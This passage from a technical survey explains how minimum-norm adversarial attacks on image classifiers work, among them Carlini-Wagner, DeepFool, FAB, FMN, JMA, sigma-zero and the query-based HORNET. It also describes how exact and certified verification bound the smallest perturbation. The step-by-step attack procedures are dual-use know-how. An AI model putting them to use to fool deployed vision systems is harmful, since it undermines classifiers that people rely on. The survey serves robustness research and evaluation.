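These replies show that white-box results can matter in practice, but not that white-box attacks are common. Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Researchers who accept this can still use white-box attacks to measure how far a picture is from a wrong label for a given model, because that distance doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to exploit it.

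### Searching for small perturbations through queries

Attacking through a substitute model works less well for minimum-norm attacks than for others, because the smallest perturbations transfer badly. In the two-pixel example, the smallest perturbation that produces t moves the picture to (0.459, 0.573), where t ties with c. Suppose the classifier under attack differs slightly from the substitute, so that c's logit is x₁ + 1.25x₂ instead of x₁ + 1.2x₂. There, c scores 1.175 and t only 1.146, so the attack fails. Going about 5% further in the same direction, to a distance of 0.460, would have been enough, but the attacker can't know this without querying the classifier under attack.

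In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest budget that makes a target model misclassify an input. They run a fixed-budget attack on a source model that they know completely, then submit the result to the target model, which returns only a label. They double the budget until the label is wrong, then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked.

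On the altered two-pixel classifier, a search that starts at 0.1 fails at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and succeeds at 0.8. It then succeeds at 0.6 and 0.5, fails at 0.45 and succeeds at 0.475. After these eight queries, the attacker has a perturbation 3% larger than the smallest one.

For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on an undefended network under the ℓ∞ norm and tested them on that network and on defended ones. These are some of the success rates:

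| Attack | Same network | Calibrated adversarial training | Defence that obfuscates gradients | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 100% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| HORNET with PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

The comparison favours HORNET in two ways. HORNET could query the target up to 20 times per picture, while the minimum-norm attacks were allowed no queries. It could also raise the ℓ∞ budget as far as 1, which is enough to replace the picture entirely, so success rates near 100% are less surprising than they look. An earlier search method that also used queries but stopped at a budget of 0.3 averaged 75% on the defended networks, compared with 98% for HORNET. The near-total failure of the minimum-norm attacks on other networks is more striking.

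HORNET with PGD found some targets harder to fool. It succeeded 69.5% of the time against a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and takes the most common prediction, and 53.5% of the time against a defence that tries to clean the picture first. Using several source models instead of one raised both figures to about 99%. Most of the benefit of querying came within the first five to seven queries.

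All the attacks in these tests were untargeted. A targeted version would have to keep raising the budget until the target model returned t. This would probably take larger perturbations, because two models that both misclassify a picture may give it different wrong labels.

It is also hard to tell from HORNET's perturbations how close the search came to the target model's true minimum. Wu and colleagues score each attack against the best results that the tested attacks achieved from the same source model, where 1 means the attack matched them. HORNET with PGD scored 0.97 on the network in the last column of the table, but an attacker with the target's own gradients might find much smaller perturbations.

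## How the minimisation problem is solved in practice

An algorithm that follows gradients can't use the constraint argmax f(x + δ) = t directly. In the two-pixel example, we can number the labels y = 0, c = 1 and t = 2. As the picture moves in a straight line from its start towards (0.459, 0.573), the classifier outputs 0 up to a distance of 0.287, then 1 up to 0.437, and 2 from there on. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the algorithm can't use it to decide which way to move or how far.

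Practical methods therefore replace the constraint with something that changes gradually. Some use a surrogate loss, a function with usable gradients that falls as the target class gets closer to being the top prediction. Others treat the decision boundary as flat near the current image and compute where it lies.

### L-BFGS with a line search

Szegedy and colleagues used the classifier's own training loss as the surrogate. They minimised

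c · (size of δ) + cross-entropy loss for the target t,

subject only to the box constraint. Their solver was L-BFGS, which uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves, and so chooses better steps than the latest gradient alone would give. One version of it handles box constraints natively.

The method needs the picture, the target, the model's gradients and a value for c. A line search finds c by running the whole optimisation for one value, checking whether the model ranks the target first, then adjusting c and running it again. Because c multiplies the size of δ in the formula, a small c penalises large perturbations only weakly. The largest working c therefore gives the smallest perturbation, although the paper says to look for the smallest working c. Carlini and Wagner's own attack puts the weight on the loss instead, like the λ used so far, so the smallest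 working weight usually gives the smallest perturbation.

Each trial value of c requires a full optimisation, with a forward and a backward pass through the network every time the solver evaluates the function. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) call the method too slow for large datasets. The method also fails when the softmax saturates, as happens after defensive distillation.

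### Seven surrogate losses

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and compared seven surrogate losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report only the MNIST results because the losses ranked the same on both datasets. Each cell below gives the mean ℓ2 distortion over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
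| 2. Rival's lead in probability, clipped at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 3. Smoothed version of loss 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 4. Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| 5. Logarithm of the target's probability, adjusted | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| 6. Rival's lead in logits, clipped at zero | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| 7. Smoothed version of loss 6 | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

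These distortions are larger than those the same paper reports for its finished attack on MNIST (3.47 compared with 1.76 for random targets), so the table is useful only for comparing the losses with each other.

Loss 6 performed best of the seven, and the finished attack uses it. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with distortions 25% to 29% above those of loss 6, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that cross-entropy was the worst. Losses 2, 3 and 4, which use raw softmax probabilities, did badly, failing on about half of the random targets and most of the hardest ones. Their low mean distortions for the hardest targets cover only the minority of attacks that succeeded.

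Carlini and Wagner explain well why raw probabilities cause trouble. Along a straight line from the original picture to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth around the original picture and one half at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore can't leave the original picture unless λ is around a million, though a λ of about 2 would be enough near the adversarial example. With λ at a million, the size of the perturbation stops affecting the search as soon as it leaves the original picture. The best λ they found for loss 4 did average about a million.

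The paper extends this argument to cross-entropy, where it seems weaker because taking the logarithm of the probability undoes the flattening. With two labels, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the rival's lead is 1 minus the target's probability, which is close to 1 at the start. Loss 5 also looks like cross-entropy up to a constant, and its result for random targets was within about 3% of the best. It is hard to be sure that the two losses match, because the paper's formula for loss 5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, and its formula for loss 1 has the wrong sign. On an ordinary network, logits clearly work better than raw probabilities, but their advantage over cross-entropy may be small.

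### The loss before and after success

In full, the winning loss is

max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − zₜ , −κ ),

where κ is the margin by which the target must lead, normally 0. Take the logits for cat, dog and truck from the beginning, with cat as the true label and dog as the target, and suppose that the attack changes them in two stages:

| Stage | cat | dog | truck | Rival's lead | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 0.5 | Cross-entropy |
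|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| Just after success | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.69 |
| Far past the boundary | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.16 |

With κ = 0, the loss is clipped at zero as soon as the score for dog equals the score for cat. The optimiser then shrinks the perturbation until the score for cat is higher again and the loss becomes positive. Cross-entropy has no such floor and keeps falling after the attack has succeeded.

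Loss 4 is flawed in a different way because it requires a probability of 0.5, although a label can rank first with less. In the two-pixel example, t ties for first place with a probability of 0.36.

### Keeping pixel values in range

L-BFGS can respect the box constraint by itself, but most of the optimisers used to train neural networks can't. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways around this:

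- **Projected descent** takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. This can confuse an optimiser with momentum, because the picture is no longer where the optimiser's last step put it.
- **Clipped descent** lets the values leave the range but clips them before they enter the network. A value that has drifted to 1.3 then has a derivative of zero, since the network sees 1 either way, and the loss gives the optimiser no reason to bring it back.
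- **A change of variables** writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1.

For a pixel value of 0.8, w is 0.693. Raising w by 1 moves the pixel to 0.967, and no increase can move it past 1. However, the same change in w moves pixels less when they are near the ends of the range. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.5 by half that amount, but a pixel at 0.99 by only 2% of it. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the attack stretches the range very slightly to avoid this. This adjustment matters on MNIST, where most of the background is pure black.

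Their attack uses the change of variables, though their results don't show that it was necessary. With the best-performing loss and random targets, the change of variables gave a mean distortion of 3.47, compared with 3.41 for projected descent and 4.11 for clipped descent.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack step by step

The finished ℓ2 attack takes a picture, a target, a margin κ and a starting weight λ. It then works as follows:

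1. Convert the picture to the variables w.
2. Compute the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation plus λ times the loss, and the gradient of this sum with respect to w.
3. Update w with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to the size of its recent gradients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of iterations.
5. Lower λ if the target came first and raise it if not, then start again.
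6. Return the closest success over all values of λ, rounded to whole brightness levels.

Step 5 is a binary search. If λ = 1 succeeds and λ = 0.1 fails, the next trial lies between them.

The search takes a lot of computation. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of λ with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 forward and backward passes for one image and one target. Most of these iterations are a precaution, since Adam got within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations but took much longer.

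When the attack fails, it is usually because it gets stuck in a poor local minimum. To counter this, it can start from several random points around the original picture, no farther away than the best adversarial example found so far. Stopping early also weakens the attack, as Zhang and Wu's results with 30 steps showed.

Rounding needs more care here than in attacks that make larger changes. The fast gradient sign method often changes every pixel value by a tenth of the full range, so rounding each one by up to half a brightness level hardly matters. On ImageNet, the mean norm of the perturbation for the easiest targets was 0.32, and each picture has 268,203 values. If the change were spread evenly, each value would move by 0.16 brightness levels, and rounding to the nearest level would erase it. The value-by-value repair mentioned earlier never failed in the reported tests.

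### Adapting the attack to ℓ0 and ℓ∞

The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time allowing it to change fewer pixels. After each success, it finds the changed pixel that contributes least, restores its original value and keeps it fixed from then on. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. A pixel's contribution is the size of its change times the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel. A pixel that moved by 0.5 where the derivative has size 0.2 contributes 0.1, while one that moved by 0.1 where the derivative has size 3 contributes 0.3, so the attack restores the first pixel even though it changed more. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change instead gave ℓ0 distances 1.5 times as large.

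The resulting set of pixels is minimal in the sense that the attack fails if one more is removed, but a different set could be smaller. For random targets on MNIST, the attack changed 16 pixels on average. The better version of the older JSMA attack, which starts with no pixels and adds them in pairs, needed 45. JSMA can't run on ImageNet because it would have to examine tens of billions of pairs at every step.

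The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem. Suppose the two largest changes are 0.500 and 0.499. The norm depends only on the first, so a gradient step shrinks that one and leaves the second free to grow. The next step does the reverse, and the search can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. Reaching 0.013, the mean for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. Each round starts from the previous solution, which keeps the total time close to that of a single ℓ2 attack.

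The gains over earlier work are much smaller for this norm. Repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps gave perturbations of size 0.014 for the same targets. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, this older method found smaller perturbations than the paper's attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although the paper says its attacks found closer examples in every comparison.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, there is a formula for the nearest point on the boundary, so no penalty weight is necessary. DeepFool applies this formula to a neural network again and again. If g is the true label's lead over some rival and ∇g is its gradient, the step to the boundary between them is

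δ = −g · ∇g / ‖∇g‖₂².

At each step, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary for every wrong label as |g| / ‖∇g‖₂, moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary and checks whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the algorithm computes new gradients and repeats. At the end, it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the input safely across the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the distances are 0.282 for c and 0.354 for t. DeepFool picks c and reaches the boundary in one step because the logits are linear. The final perturbation has a norm of 0.287.

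DeepFool needs only the picture and the model. Few steps are necessary, but each one takes a forward pass and a gradient for every label. The main weakness is that it stops at the first boundary it crosses. Carlini and Wagner compared it with the best case of their own attack:

| Dataset | DeepFool, mean ℓ2 norm | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
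| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

In exchange for the smaller norms, their attack took 10 to 100 times as long.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool for untargeted attacks. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to a chosen target label by using only the boundary between the target and the true label, and continuing until the target is the top-1 label. Without the loop over all the other labels, each step needs the gradients of two logits instead of 1,000 on ImageNet.

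The shortcut considers only t and y, not other labels. In the two-pixel example, the first step leads to (0.55, 0.55), where t ties with y but c scores higher than both. The formula then gives a step of length zero because t and y are already tied. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm would stay there forever without a slight overshoot. Measuring the gap between t and the highest-scoring other label at each step would avoid this. From (0.55, 0.55), a step to the boundary between t and c gives a total perturbation of 0.439, close to the true minimum of 0.437.

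Labib and colleagues also let the user set a minimum confidence. In their example, ordinary DeepFool turns a goose into an albatross with a change of 0.23%, leaving the two labels with nearly equal confidence, at 48.51% and 48.57%. Their version turns the same goose into a mongoose with 95.10% confidence and a change of 1.57%. The larger change is due partly to the higher confidence and partly to the more distant label, but we can't tell from one example how much each contributes.

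### FAB and the pull towards the original picture

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack that uses DeepFool's flat approximation but differs from DeepFool in three main ways. It computes the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current picture and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. It takes the box constraint into account when computing these points, whereas DeepFool ignores the box and clips afterwards. After each success, it moves 10% of the way back to the original picture and continues from there instead of stopping, as DeepFool does.

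For example, suppose a black picture has two pixels, u and v, and the true label leads by 1 − u − 0.5v − v². The nearest point where the lead reaches zero is about 0.690 away. The v² term doesn't affect the gradient at the start, so the flat approximation puts the boundary too far away. The nearest point on this approximate boundary is (0.8, 0.4). The lead there is −0.16, so DeepFool stops, with a perturbation of size 0.894 before the extra 2% is added.

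FAB's first step reaches the same point. It then retreats to (0.72, 0.36), where the gradient shows that v has become more effective. The next step leads to about (0.702, 0.351), which is still a success, at a distance of 0.784. Further steps reduce this slowly. (For simplicity, this leaves out a small overshoot that FAB also uses.)

The average puts a weight of at most 0.1 on the point nearest to the original, so it stays close to the current picture. It needs to stay close because the flat approximation is only reliable near where the algorithm computed it, and the original picture may be far from there.

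Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and three extra forward passes at the end refine the result. But the backward pass must compute the gradients of all the logits, which takes a lot of time and memory with 1,000 labels. Croce and Hein therefore offer a "targeted" version that uses only the boundary with one chosen label. This reduces the computation needed for an untargeted attack, but it doesn't solve the problem in the standard definition because it accepts any misclassification as a success.

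On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five ℓ2 budgets for each, FAB with 100 random starts reduced average accuracy to 35.6%, compared with 45.1% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 56.1% for DeepFool. With ten starts, FAB reached 36.4% and took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST digits, while Carlini-Wagner took 944 seconds. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the fixed-budget attack PGD did slightly better than FAB, lowering accuracy to 31.8% compared with 33.2%.

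FAB also has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 90.2% under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.3% under FAB.

### DDN and FMN

The third way to avoid a penalty weight is to run a fixed-budget attack and change the budget after every step. Rony and colleagues did this for the ℓ2 norm with DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm). The gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its norm ε. If the current picture fools the model, ε shrinks by a small percentage, and otherwise it grows. DDN then rescales the perturbation to norm ε.

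Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms in their Fast Minimum-norm attack, FMN. For a targeted attack, its loop is:

1. Compute the rival's lead over the target and the gradient of this lead.
2. If the target isn't first, increase ε.
3. If the target is first, save the perturbation if it is the smallest success so far, and reduce ε.
4. Take a step that lowers the rival's lead, shrink the perturbation to norm ε if it is larger than that, and clip the picture to the box.
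5. Repeat with slightly smaller adjustments, and return the smallest success at the end.

Until the first success, step 2 uses the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary described earlier. After that, step 2 multiplies ε by 1 + γ, and step 3 multiplies it by 1 − γ. Suppose that the true minimum is 0.437, that γ is 0.1 and that the attack always finds the best perturbation for each ε. After a success at 0.5, step 3 lowers ε to 0.45, which also succeeds, and then to 0.405, which fails. Step 2 then raises ε to 0.446, which succeeds and is the smallest successful value so far. Because γ shrinks during the run, down to 0.0001 in the experiments, these swings around the boundary become very small.

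FMN drops DDN's exact rescaling, because forcing the perturbation to a set length hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. For ℓ0, step 4 shrinks the perturbation by keeping only its ε largest changes. FMN also uses logits instead of DDN's cross-entropy, and needs no starting value for ε. It can start from a real picture of the target class, after ten halvings of the distance between that picture and the original.

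Each step of either attack takes one forward and one backward pass. The table gives the median ℓ2 norm for targeted attacks with 1,000 forward passes. The number in brackets is how many passes each attack took to get within 10% of its own final value. "Robust" networks are those adversarially trained under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary network | MNIST, robust network | CIFAR-10, robust network |
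|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.33 (100) | 6.97 (913) | 1.08 (56) |
| DDN | 2.29 (12) | 2.20 (149) | 1.09 (18) |
| FMN | 2.28 (11) | 1.89 (136) | 1.03 (25) |

The three attacks find almost the same distance on the ordinary network, but FMN and DDN find it faster. The robust MNIST network is harder to attack, and 1,000 passes were far too few for the Carlini-Wagner attack. All these values use the best of several runs per picture with different settings, so a single run would normally do worse.

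FMN did worse than DDN on another MNIST network, one trained to have mathematically guaranteed robustness. Its median perturbation was 1.85, compared with 1.33 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suspect that FMN's first steps go wrong because such networks are nearly flat around the original picture and have noisy gradients.

### JMA

The attacks described so far use one or two logits at a time. *JMA*, a two-step attack, uses the gradients of all the logits together, arranged in a matrix J with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. If the network were linear, a perturbation δ would change the logits by exactly Jδ.

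The first step takes a desired change d in the logits as given and finds the smallest perturbation that produces it:

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with squared norm dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

The second step chooses the d with the smallest squared norm in this formula among all the changes that would put the target first. This is a standard optimisation problem with a single solution, and existing solvers handle it well.

The two-pixel example shows why the second step is worth the effort. Label t has to make up 0.56 on c, and y isn't an obstacle here. There are many ways to split this amount between raising t's logit and lowering c's:

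| Change in t's logit | Change in c's logit | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.560 |
| +0.28 | −0.28 | 0.469 |
| +0.56 | 0 | 0.4374 |
| +0.546 | −0.014 | 0.4373 |

Splitting the change evenly between raising t's logit and lowering c's gives the smallest change in the logits, but it takes a perturbation 7% larger than the best one. Raising t's logit takes a smaller perturbation than lowering c's, because increasing the second pixel to raise t's logit also raises c's.

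A real network isn't linear, so one round may not be enough. If the target doesn't rank first, JMA takes a short step in the computed direction and recomputes J. Once the target ranks first, six halvings bring the picture back towards the boundary. JMA needs a step size and a limit on the number of rounds, and each round requires the gradient of every logit. JMA fails if the rows of J become dependent, because the inverse in the formula then doesn't exist. This happened occasionally in long runs.

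On a network that recognises German traffic signs, the fastest setting of JMA succeeded on 98% of the pictures, taking 2.5 seconds per picture. With a smaller step size, it succeeded on 81% and took 7.4 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 82% with its longest search, which took 1,885 seconds per picture. An attack that ran for more than an hour counted as a failure.

However, JMA's perturbations were larger, with a reported distortion of 0.00016 compared with 0.000079 for Carlini-Wagner at those similar success rates. The paper calls this measure the mean square error but gives the formula for its square root. The values look like true mean squares, in which case JMA's ℓ2 norm was about 1.4 times as large. JMA therefore reaches a chosen label quickly on this kind of classifier, but it is not the best way to measure the distance to that label. It also loses much of its speed with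 2,000 classes, where an attack took between 160 and 446 seconds depending on the step size.

JMA has a clearer advantage on networks that don't have one logit per label. Some classifiers give each label a code of several bits and choose the label whose code best matches the outputs, so an attacker has to change many outputs at once. Against a traffic-sign classifier that uses such a code, JMA succeeded on 98% of the images and an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack on 31%.

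### σ-zero

Counting changed values is the hardest case for gradients, and σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues mentioned earlier, replaces the count with a smooth approximation. Each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.091, and no change contributes 0. The sum is close to the true count when every change is either large or zero.

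The slope of this function makes the perturbation sparse. The function is about 1,000 times as steep at a change of 0.01 as at 0.5, so the optimiser pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones. An ℓ2 penalty instead pushes hardest on the largest changes.

Small changes rarely reach exactly zero this way, and each one left over would still count in full. σ-zero therefore resets all changes below a threshold to zero after every gradient step. The threshold rises while the attack is succeeding, which resets more changes, and falls when it fails. This is similar to FMN's adjustment of ε, but σ-zero needs no preset limit on how many values may change.

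The attack needs one forward and one backward pass per step. Like the others, it can change more values than necessary, because removing any one of them may break the attack even when a quite different, smaller set would work. Cinà and colleagues report that it found smaller ℓ0 perturbations than competing sparse attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with higher success rates and without lengthy tuning. Their formulation is untargeted, but it can be made targeted by replacing the true label's lead with the rival's lead over t.

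## How close attacks come to the smallest perturbation

If a perturbation makes the target the top-1 prediction, its norm is an upper bound on the targeted distance, which is the norm of the smallest such perturbation. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a certain size works, and failed attacks don't prove this, however many there are.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found upper and lower bounds on the smallest perturbation for a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For one input, they found a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.05 that changes the advice, and proved that no perturbation of up to 0.025 does. The network is therefore robust for this input at a budget of 0.02 and not at 0.06, but whether it is robust at 0.04 is unknown. The perturbation they found might be the smallest possible or almost twice as large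 as necessary.

Testing the midpoint, 0.0375, would halve the interval, and five such tests would narrow it to less than 0.001. But a single test can take hours. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

These are bounds on the untargeted distance. The lower bound also holds for every target label, because no target can be closer than the nearest wrong label. The upper bound holds only for the label that the perturbation produced.

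### Why exact answers are hard for ReLU networks

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. If we knew which of these each ReLU did, the network would be a linear function, and finding the smallest perturbation would be easy. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two cases. Even the collision-avoidance networks, with only 300 ReLUs each, have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

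Katz and colleagues prove that no shortcut works for every network unless one also exists for 3-SAT, a famously hard logic puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause with three parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

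The result for a clause is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 otherwise. The sum of these results over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses. A method that could quickly tell whether some input makes a ReLU network output a given number could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method for linear problems. It temporarily allows the ReLUs to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs aren't enough. Proving one property for 41 of the collision-avoidance networks still took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total.

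### Encoding a ReLU with a 0/1 variable

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, apply a standard type of solver to the problem of finding the smallest perturbation. Mixed-integer programming minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose a ReLU has input s and output h, and that s must lie between l (negative) and u (positive). A variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, then records which case applies:

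- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s,
- h ≤ u · a,
- h ≤ s − l · (1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0 and s to be at most 0. If a = 1, they force h to equal s, which must then be at least 0. The rest of the minimisation problem is easy to add, because the box constraint and the inequalities that put the target first are also linear, and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms need no further 0/1 variables.

The solver splits on these variables, but it can often discard a whole group of combinations without checking each one. It lets the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the perturbation size for the group. If this bound is larger than the smallest perturbation found so far, the group can't contain the minimum. The upper and lower bounds approach each other as the solver runs, so stopping it early gives an interval that contains the minimum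 size.

Many ReLUs don't need a 0/1 variable. In the toy network from the beginning, the ReLU's input is 2x₁ − x₂ and the picture is (0.6, 0.4). If each pixel can change by at most 0.2, the ReLU's input stays between 0.2 and 1.4, so its output always equals its input. With a limit of 0.3, the input can range from −0.1 to 1.7, so the output can either equal the input or be 0 when the input is negative.

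Solving time depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The network trained to be easy to verify had an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per picture, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained network had 546, and the solver took 136 seconds.

Their largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, had 107,496 ReLUs. At a budget of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test set, but the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered pictures, which need no proof.

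The exact results also show that a fixed-budget attack can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robust accuracy. On one MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 60.8%, but the exact value was 51.0%. At a budget of 0.1, PGD's estimate for a network of the same design was only 0.3 percentage points too high.

### Certified lower bounds

Certified methods skip the case-by-case search and compute only a lower bound on the smallest perturbation. The simplest one computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Each range contains every value the number can take, but it can be much too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so adding their ranges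 gives −4 to 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods track how the numbers depend on the inputs, which avoids this error but takes more computation.

On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared several certified bounds with the exact targeted distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best bound was less than half the true value. A wide gap between a certified bound and the smallest perturbation an attack finds can therefore be due to a loose bound, even if the attack is strong.

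### An attack compared with proven minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) directly measured the gap between targeted attacks and the smallest perturbation in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels for ten MNIST digits, which gave 90 problems per network and norm. They tested a network with three layers of 24 ReLUs and 97% accuracy, and a version of it with adversarial training.

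For each problem, they first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack to get an upper bound. They then used Reluplex to repeatedly halve the interval between zero and this bound until it was narrower than 0.001. Many searches ran out of time. The table covers only those that finished, and its last column gives the average of the improvements on each problem.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack, mean | Proven minimum, mean | Average improvement |
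|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack came fairly close on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Gradient descent reached the true minimum if they first moved the image a small step in the right direction, but random first steps didn't help much. An attacker wouldn't know the right direction, so restarting from random points doesn't reliably fix the problem. The failures also tended to cluster on particular images. For one image of a 9, the proven minima on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the perturbations the attack found.

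The searches that finished on the ordinary network were probably the easier ones. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 in those cases and about 0.078 in the other 52, where the gap to the smallest perturbation is unknown. The study also leaves out the ℓ2 norm, which the original definition used.

The gap had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 problems that finished for both under the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial training raised the mean proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, where the attack alone would have given 4.3. Since the minima are proven, the improvement can't be due to hidden gradients. But adversarial training made the minimum smaller in 7 of the 35 problems.

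### What verification can handle in 2025 and 2026

Most verification tools now check whether any perturbation within a given budget can change the label, so finding the minimum means running them repeatedly with different budgets. VNN-COMP compares these tools every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which computes certified bounds on a graphics card and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

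The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark for VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's large ImageNet networks. But being listed shows only that tools attempted a network, not how often they reached an answer. Exact methods still scale poorly to large networks (*E-Globe*, 2026).

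Memory is one limit on complete proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a network's weights over two graphics cards and obtained a complete proof for a large CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition. In tests on wide, fully connected networks, this reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39%. It helps less when the tool also splits the problem into cases, because most of the memory then goes to the settings it tunes for each ReLU.

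A method that would eventually find the exact answer may not do so in the time available. The 2026 competition allowed six hours per benchmark, an average of 3.6 minutes per question if there are 100. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses limits of 60 or 300 seconds and notes that they make a complete method incomplete in practice. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets a limit of 150 seconds and reports that its bounds, without splitting, did better on its benchmarks than established tools that split. *E-Globe* bounds the answer from both sides and stops as soon as either bound settles the question.

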